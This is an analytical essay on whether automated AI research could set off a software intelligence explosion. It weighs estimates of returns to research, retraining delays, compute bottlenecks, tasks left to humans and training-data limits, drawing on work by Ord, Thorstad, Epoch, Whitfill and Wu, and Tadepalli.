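Training is the most closely studied step. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, points out that a company can use better training methods either to train a more capable model or to train an equally capable one in half the time. In the note's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. A sixth doubling, spent entirely on shorter training, lets the whole round go twice as fast. Retraining therefore delays the acceleration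 by about a fifth but doesn't stop it. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling of software would be enough to double the pace without retraining, two are needed with it.

A sudden start lengthens the delay. When Forethought modelled a laboratory that automates its research while training still takes 100 days, the time to reach infinity rose from 8 months to 27 on moderate assumptions, and from 1.3 months to 4.6 on the most extreme ones. Starting with 30-day training runs roughly doubled the wait instead of tripling it.

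These calculations assume that training times can fall without limit and that companies can spread the work over enough chips at once. Ord expects there to be a minimum training time. The two views differ only once training times approach that minimum, so its length matters more than whether it exists. In early 2025, by Forethought's figures, leading companies released a new model every one to two years and trained it in about three months. If training had still taken three months and everything else had taken no time, rounds could have become four to eight times shorter.

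### From human speed to machine speed

Ord combines these limits into a path that he finds quite plausible. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off. Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase, and the acceleration fades before that phase ends.

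The final plateau could be far below perfect intelligence. Progress could stop at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because training data is scarce in fields where people write little down. It could even stop earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

The path depends on how much each round improves AI, as well as how long the round takes. Ord assumes that every round improves AI by the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, progress in the machine-speed phase would be linear. If the percentage grew with each round, progress would keep accelerating even after rounds had reached their minimum length.

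The theorem gives sceptics a good argument against a curve that turns vertical, which hardly anyone forecasts, because a process made of training runs and factories can't complete infinitely many rounds in a few years. Sandberg notes that infinities also appear in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, where they show the limits of the theory without discrediting it elsewhere. He criticises growth economists for choosing equations that rule infinities out.

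The theorem does little to rule out a fast explosion. Ord thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, could be dangerously fast. His analysis also counts against Nathan Lambert's condition that each model must yield a bigger improvement than the last, because equal improvements are enough for acceleration while each round still takes less time than the one before.

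A sceptic would do better to argue about how short rounds can get and how much each one gains. Shortening rounds from twelve months to six would, by itself, at most double the pace, while shortening them to two weeks could raise it 26-fold. Rising difficulty might also mean that a two-week round gains less than a twelve-month round once did.

### The same progress on different scales

All of this treats A as a number, but there is no agreed way to put a number on intelligence. David Thorstad says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a claim about a singularity must first specify which quantity will grow, and he chooses general intelligence. Ord sees two difficulties with this choice. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. François Chollet, for example, identifies it with how efficiently a system learns new abilities, not with the abilities themselves. Second, even if everyone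 agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much.

Chess shows why the second difficulty matters. The theory behind chess ratings assigns each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The rating is a logarithm of that strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If chess programs gain 40 points a year, their ratings grow linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every decade. Both descriptions are correct, so when someone cites chess ratings as evidence of diminishing returns, their conclusion depends partly on their choice of scale.

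Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, and double exponential growth into exponential growth. Whether growth is faster than exponential, and whether returns rise or diminish, can therefore depend on the scale. A singularity remains on the logarithmic scale, because if A goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, at the same date. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Growth that is singular on one measure is also singular on any similar measure.

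Some popular measures can give differently shaped growth curves for the same progress. Imagine a system whose chance of making a mistake in an hour of work falls by one percentage point a year, from 4% to zero. The average time between its mistakes goes from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, so a steady improvement on the first scale is a singularity on the second. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

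METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord warns that it behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. The test's tasks stop at 16 hours, and METR says the current version can't measure longer horizons. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality.

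The same caution applies to efficiency, the A of the simplest models. A system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work whose quality nobody can check automatically. But those models leave less freedom in the choice of scale. Doubling A means that the same chips do twice as much research, which would no longer be true if A were replaced with its logarithm. The condition for acceleration in those models therefore does not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, as long as someone can measure research output.

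Comparisons of time depend even less on the choice of scale. If AI achieves in one year what people alone would have achieved in ten, that holds on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. In this respect, the claim that progress is fast is firmer than the claim that it is faster than exponential.

### What a finite record can show

Past growth cannot prove that a process is singular, because Ord's conditions concern the whole infinite series of rounds. In the halving-rounds example, the two columns are identical for the first 45 months, so an observer with perfect data up to that point could not have told which process would reach infinity three months later and which would settle into steady growth.

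Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. Suppose a measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord calculates that if the pattern continued, A would grow as e to the power 0.05t², with t in months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in a year and more than three trillion-fold in two. But A would be finite at every date, so there would be no singularity, though many people would take the first three months for the start of one.

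Human population once appeared to be heading for a singularity. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years and announced in 1960 that population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. On such a curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so with ten years left it would have to double within five. Through the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than many demographers' forecasts. Growth then fell behind the curve, from about 1993 by the article's account, although Sandberg dates the departure to 1970. Sandberg also describes a later version of the model that removes the singularity by allowing for the limits of human reproduction.

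A finite record can't rule out singular growth either, since faster gains later could make up for slow ones now. Ord still counts returns above or below the threshold as some evidence, but he would also look at how those returns are changing and how far and how quickly rounds can shrink. Near the threshold, small differences lead to very different futures, and present measures of AI are too rough to detect those differences. Round length is much easier to measure, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report it, especially for initial training and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

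## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that measured returns to research diminish. People who expect an explosion often build this into their models. In Jones's equation, diminishing returns mean that β is above 0, but the loop fades only if β is also larger than λ.

### Eighteen times the research

The best-known measurements come from the economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared each technology's growth rate with the number of people working on it. They calculated that number by dividing total research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, so this "effective number of researchers" also includes spending on equipment.

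Bloom and colleagues found the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips that Thorstad uses. They also found declines in a variety of other industries, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

Thorstad gives two more examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

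These figures show that β is above 0, but not that it is above λ. The chip figures suggest it is below λ. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research input doubled just over four times. That is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of research, or a returns ratio of about 5. Each doubling of transistors raised the research needed to keep up the pace by only about 14%. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, chip progress would have accelerated sharply.

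Chips were not doing the research that improved them, so the industry had to hire people, and the number it could hire did not double every two years. Drugs and crops don't do research either. In AI, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so falling output per researcher doesn't by itself put the returns ratio below 1. This is the main reply to the second premise. Eth and Davidson make the same comparison with hardware, for which Davidson had earlier estimated a ratio of about 7, or about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. They say both figures may be somewhat too high.

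The chip industry shows that research productivity can fall steeply even when the returns ratio is high. Whether AI software has a high ratio is a separate empirical question.

### Are ideas getting harder to find in general?

Part of the case for a general decline in research productivity is indirect. In standard growth models, economic growth depends on the number of researchers and how productive each one is. Inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak, so many economists inferred that researchers had become less productive.

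Teresa Fort and four colleagues tested that inference with more than four decades of data on research spending, patents and growth at individual firms. According to the Economic Innovation Group, they found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that the relationship between a firm's ideas and its growth was roughly stable. Trends that affected all firms, whatever ideas they had, had pulled growth down. The group suggests slower spread of ideas between firms, slower growth in the supply of labour, and regulation that protects large incumbents as possible causes.

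Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms may have started filing more of them for smaller advances. If so, each patent should have added less to growth, but Fort and colleagues found no such decline.

Their result weakens the case that diminishing returns apply to all research. It barely affects the chip figures, which rest on transistor counts rather than firm growth. It also has little bearing on self-improvement inside an AI company, where the output that matters is better AI, which the company can use immediately.

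### Thorstad's case from the nature of problems

Thorstad argues that research in general gets harder because the easy problems are solved first, much as the easy fish are caught first in a pond that is never restocked. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems, not from whoever works on them, so replacing human researchers with AI can't remove it. He allows one partial exception, because some of the difficulty comes from how much researchers must learn before they can contribute, and AI is very good at absorbing knowledge.

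Thorstad adds that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but the AI workforce also compounds. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before. After ten doublings, the next one takes about 58 times as much work as the first, but the same computers now support 1,024 times as many AI researchers, who finish it about 18 times faster. Thorstad defines diminishing productivity in terms of what a fixed amount of research achieves, but in a self-improvement loop the amount of research grows.

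Thorstad's argument has more force against a long explosion. The hypothesis he attacks requires AI to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and growth that starts fast often slows well before that point. He makes this point against David Chalmers, who supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns will hold up through many later rounds. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or that it was a difference in general intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

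Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Research that goes only that far might be enough for a burst of progress that takes AI systems from matching human researchers to moderately outperforming them.

### What chess implies

In a post for Princeton CITP, Edward Felten examines how much ability extra computing brings by plotting the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate.

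Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He also points out that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, though few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Felten then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

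dI/dt = log I

This is the T log T growth described earlier. Between time 1,000 and time 10,000, for example, intelligence rises about 13-fold, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

The weak point is the inference from chess ratings to design. Chess ratings are a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on them can describe exponential growth in the odds of winning. More importantly, in the simple model of the loop, efficiency, rather than a rating, feeds back into research, because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can run. By Felten's own account, the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially. Whether a loop built on such progress would fade depends on how much research the progress took.

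The research group Epoch AI has made that estimate for chess programs, with a central value of 0.8 for the returns ratio. This supports the sceptics, but much more mildly than Felten's equation suggests. At that ratio, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so the loop slows gradually. Felten's argument is stronger if what matters is the ability of each researcher and not the number of researchers, since a large gain in efficiency may produce only a small gain in ability.

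### Estimating the ratio for AI software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways to estimate how research effort turns into ideas in a 2024 paper, and Eth and Davidson rely on Epoch's estimates of this kind. The basic method compares two growth rates. When software improves at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grows steadily, the extra effort must be exactly cancelling the extra difficulty. In Jones's equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. It follows that:

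r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

To measure efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance, such as a score on an image recognition test, and track the computing power needed to reach it. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months. Effort is harder to measure, so Epoch used the number of researchers in the field. Since both series are noisy, Epoch fitted a statistical model instead of dividing one rate by the other.

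The table gives Epoch's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them. The last column shows what each would mean for a fully automated loop with fixed hardware.

| Field | Returns ratio | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (optimisation under simple constraints) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
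| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Four of the five estimates are above 1. But the 90% range for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five to the most advanced AI, runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the feedback loop could still fade. Counting researchers may also misstate research effort if their average quality changed as the field grew.

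They also looked at algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large datasets improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year, which would give a ratio of 4. They rightly advise extra caution about this estimate, since few programmers work on inventing better algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought the ratio could be up to twice as high because gains in training combine with gains from other sources, such as better ways of prompting a model or running it faster. They thought it could plausibly double again because AI also gains new abilities, which measures of efficiency don't capture. Their resulting best guess was a ratio between about 1 and 4.

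They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. All the past progress had happened while computing power was growing rapidly, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. That growth also kept opening up new scales at which nobody had yet looked for better algorithms, a source of easy discoveries that would end if hardware were fixed.

The final range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so it barely indicates whether the loop would accelerate. Each doubling would take twice as long as the one before at 0.5, and about 30% less time at 2. The adjustments are also as large as the range itself, so the result is more an informed guess about AI software than a measurement of it.

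### Why the estimates differ

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a newer estimate using the same ratio of growth rates, but they count computing power as well as people as research effort. By their figures, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew slightly more than threefold, so they assume that total research effort tripled every year. One widely used estimate is that the efficiency of language model training also tripled every year, which gives them a ratio of 1, exactly on the dividing line.

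Small changes to either growth rate would change the result. The table applies their formula to the estimates of algorithmic progress they collected. The middle column uses their assumption that research effort triples every year. The last column assumes it only doubles, as it might if we counted only people and used the lower figure for staff growth.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Ratio if effort triples yearly | Ratio if effort doubles yearly |
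|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (initial training, earlier estimate) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

So estimates of the ratio range from 0.4 to 3.3 even without any disagreement about theory. Two choices account for most of this range. The first is whether to count only initial training or also everything that companies do to a model afterwards. The two estimates that include everything differ by almost a factor of three. The second is whether to count computing power as research effort. Leaving it out makes the ratio look higher, because it credits researchers with gains that came partly from having more computers.

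The first two rows come from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some of the best ideas of the past decade help only when there is a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. In that case, algorithmic progress would have looked rapid in past data because computing power was always growing. But if a company automated its research and kept its hardware fixed, capability would soon stop rising, however good the new algorithms were.

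### How strong the loop is now

The returns ratio describes a loop in which AI does all the research. Today it does only part, so a loop with a ratio above 1 could still be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its present strength by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, which is the returns ratio of 1;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
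- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The loop sustains acceleration if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. One point separates two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude model, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Given existing data on the other two quantities, the loop sustains acceleration if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

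To see how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

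Naam is more pessimistic. In September 2026, he estimated that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In a later essay on AI agents, he attributed this weakness to diminishing returns at every step, which would remain even if fully autonomous AI did all the research and coding. He also said the conclusion should change as better data arrive.

Cunningham and colleagues' model also gives a factor like Naam's if AI helps researchers less than Anthropic's staff believe. In a 2026 survey by METR, technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point, which leaves the loop 3.4 times too weak. A gain of 1.4 times would be about 2% a point, which leaves it seven times too weak. The answer therefore depends heavily on people's reports of their own productivity, which they are not very good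 at judging.

The loop could also have been too weak on average over the 16 points but strong enough by the end. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the benefit of each point has been rising, because recent models are useful for research in a way that early ones were not. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. They don't claim that this has happened.

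According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Their conclusion lowers the odds compared with a world in which β is zero. But Bloom and colleagues also found that progress in chips took more and more research effort, even though the returns ratio there was about 5. The unit of progress also matters. Each additional point on Epoch's index takes about 17% more effective computing power, so each point would take more effort than the last even if researchers were as productive as ever. To show that the loop will fade, one would need to know how quickly the effort needed for progress rises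 compared with the research that the progress makes possible.

### From human researchers to machines

All these estimates use past research by people who had some help from AI to predict what AI would do alone. Cunningham and colleagues state the assumption behind this. They combine human labour, AI labour and computing power into a single quantity of research effort, and assume that all of it meets the same rising difficulty. They say the true relationship depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from people, and that both are poorly understood.

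Some of the differences favour AI. When a field grows quickly, it may have to take on less able or less experienced people, so the real research effort grows more slowly than the headcount, whereas new copies of a model are as good as the first. People also need longer to reach the frontier as knowledge accumulates, which makes research harder for them. Thorstad accepts that this may apply less to AI. For both reasons, data on human research would understate the ratio for AI.

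But near-identical models tend to repeat one another's work, as Lambert argues, and probably more than the people in the data, who had different training and interests. If λ is lower for identical AI systems than it was for people, the ratio is lower too. The data also come from years when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. In an automated laboratory with fixed hardware, ever more researchers would share the same computers for their experiments, and the past data don't directly show how well that would work.

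The method may stop working when it is most needed. The ratio of growth rates equals λ/β only while progress is steady. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If research effort jumps like that, its growth rate rises before the results arrive, so the ratio will be too low. If AI then speeds up progress, the estimate will be wrong again until growth is steady again.

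The ratio also changes as AI improves. Any fixed amount of hardware must have some best possible software, and Eth and Davidson point out that the ratio has to fall to zero as AI approaches that limit. They see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. They expect the first AI systems able to automate AI research to need far more computing power for training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for greater efficiency. Thorstad would answer that improvements could still be hard to find, even if there is a lot of room for them. Eth and Davidson also think timing matters, because the ratio will have fallen less if AI takes over the research sooner.

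## Whether compute and unautomated tasks hold back self-improvement

In the simplest model of a software explosion, every gain in efficiency supports more AI researchers, who make progress faster. But research also uses computing power for experiments, because researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but only enough spare chips to test the ideas of a thousand, good returns to thinking might not help it much.

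### How far thinking can replace computing power

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of thinking rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ% more computing power per unit of thinking. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

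Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for combining the two:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is total research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of thinking, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and F all start at 1. If thinking grows tenfold while computing power stays fixed, research effort at σ = 0.5 rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The table gives the result for other values.

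| σ | Thinking grows 10 times | Thinking grows 1,000 times | Thinking grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below σ = 1 there is a ceiling, and at σ = 0.5 a tenfold increase in thinking already gets most of the way to it. This changes the condition for a runaway. With hardware fixed and AI able to do all the thinking, Whitfill and Wu's conditions translate into the duplication and difficulty parameters as follows:

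- if σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the simplest model;
- if σ is exactly 1, (1−γ)λ must exceed β;
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative.

The middle case is much stricter. With equal weights, a loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 fades, because half of 0.6 is less than 0.4. The last case requires improvements to get easier as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

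### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. They looked at how the mix of computing power and staff changed as computing power got cheaper relative to wages.

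They ran the analysis in two ways. In the first, the input alongside thinking is computing power, and the estimated σ is 2.58. That makes the two strong substitutes, so tenfold thinking would raise research effort about 4.6 times in the example above. In the second, it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimated σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of about zero would make the two inputs almost perfect complements.

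Both answers come from the same spending pattern. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power and a shrinking share on staff. The first analysis uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages, so it implies that companies were replacing people with computing power. The second uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose relative to wages because those models were growing so fast. Companies kept paying for these experiments despite the rising price, which implies that extra staff could not replace them.

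There is some reason to prefer the second version. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power were the right input. The second version also fits the common-sense idea that larger models need larger experiments.

Its data are worse, though. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, even though they want to measure its effect. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final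 training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training, but the gap between them leaves little confidence in the assumed ratio.

The evidence for substitutes is also weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as agreeing with the main results, but when they calculated the price of computing power another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value slightly below 1 suggests complements, but this one is too close to 1 for the data to distinguish complements from substitutes.

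Even an accurate estimate of how easily thinking can replace experiments would come from years when the companies were adding human staff. Automation could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands while hardware barely changed. Thinking might replace experiments easily at first and hardly at all after that, in which case progress would speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary the labour and computing power they give teams, or at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

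### The tasks that AI cannot do

People can also be the scarce input. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) build on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease" to argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The published version gives the example of farming, where productivity rose so quickly that its share of the economy shrank. Growth then depended less on further gains in farming and more on slower sectors.

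New Things Under the Sun (2022), a website that explains research on innovation, describes a model that divides invention into many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines can do every task, growth can accelerate, because a richer economy builds more machine inventors. But if some tasks still need people, and those tasks are important enough, growth settles at a steady rate, because the remaining work still depends on people even as machines do their part ever faster.

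Suppose a research project has 100 equally demanding tasks and AI can do 90 of them. The human researchers move to the last ten, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If the project needs every task in fixed proportion, it speeds up tenfold and no further, even if AI does its share instantly.

The ceiling is higher if more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for it. With unlimited AI labour and a fixed number of people, the greatest possible multiple of the original research effort is:

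(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures substitution between research tasks. The table shows how much it matters.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as his central value for σ, and other models of AI and growth use 0.5 to 0.67. These values are based largely on how easily machines replace workers across whole economies, so they may not fit an AI laboratory. If they are roughly right, a few unautomated tasks would prevent runaway self-improvement but not a very large burst of progress. Even at σ = 0, automating 90% of tasks allows up to ten times the research effort, so anyone who argues that unautomated tasks will keep research close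 to its present pace must also argue that AI will leave most of the work to people.

The same thing can happen inside the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that needs compute for two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both start out using the same amount, cutting one to zero only halves the total. Some processes also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on chips is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses most of the compute.

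### Efficiency and capability

The ceiling stays fixed only if the share of tasks that require humans stays constant. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, worked out how fast that share must shrink for a software explosion to happen.

He separates efficiency from capability, which in his model is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both depend on the general level of AI technology, which improves according to Jones's equation. When that level rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). With hardware and human staff fixed, an explosion requires both of these:

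- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. That limit then rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research.

Progress can also slow if AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more would still have the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers, even if AI learned to do almost every task. Greater capability would only spread the same AI labour across more tasks. The workforce would stop growing while research kept getting harder, so progress would slow. In the long run, the rate of progress is limited by whichever improves more slowly, AI's capability or its efficiency, and faster gains in the other can't make up for it.

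Each condition can also be written as a returns ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses the same ratio of growth rates as the earlier estimates and counts only staff as research effort. He combines four estimates of efficiency, giving most attention to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for better hardware. In his central estimates, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 4% less time than the one before.

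Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then uses 96 tasks from METR's test to estimate how work is distributed between short and long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His estimate of the capability ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

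Tadepalli's capability estimate rests on strong assumptions. He treats length as the only thing that makes a task difficult, so an AI that can do one eight-hour task can do them all. But a research director might need only an hour to choose between two projects, and that hour could be harder to automate than a week of programming. He also assumes that the pattern he finds in METR's tasks holds for much longer tasks, the ones sceptics most doubt AI can do.

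Still, his central figure leaves a wide margin. If we change only how quickly a longer horizon automates the remaining work, using his lowest value, the ratio falls to about 1.4. It also falls to about 1.4 if we instead assume that tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Making both changes lowers it to about 0.5, and human-only tasks then stop the explosion.

To allow for uncertainty in all the figures at once, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations.

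| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of input combinations that lead to an explosion when Tadepalli draws each input from a range chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. People who dismiss an explosion because some research tasks will always need a human may therefore be relying on the weaker objection.

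The model also leaves out the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied. Its chips only run AI researchers, so it can't show a shortage of computing power for experiments or for training new models. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, an explosion could fail in many of the simulations that count as successes. Other omissions could make the model underestimate the chance of an explosion. It treats an AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task, and AI never fully automates research in the model, although some forecasters expect full automation within a few years.

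### Training data

AI also needs data to learn research skills. Transformer reports that Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, expects this to delay an intelligence explosion. A model can practise programming on its own, but it is much harder to practise coordinating dozens of research projects or running a computing cluster the size of a small city. People have never written down much of what they know about these jobs, so even a model that learned more from each example would have too few examples to learn from.

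Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin training. He also expects the first attempt to fail, and that it would take more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Such delays could add several years to the process.

Companies that build practice environments for AI already face a version of the problem. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told the publication Transformer that the supply of experts limits the work. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. He also says that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

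Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that learning can require little data, as people show. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Davidson also expects money to solve much of the data problem, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

The example of the teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it within months. Reed thinks they would be particularly weak at inventing new paradigms of that kind. His TSMC example is a weaker objection to a software explosion, because making chips isn't part of the software loop. That loop also doesn't need every kind of skill. Cunningham and colleagues describe an acceleration confined to "narrow" capabilities, meaning those useful for improving algorithms. A shortage of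 data about law or medicine wouldn't slow this acceleration, though it would limit what the resulting systems could do in other areas.

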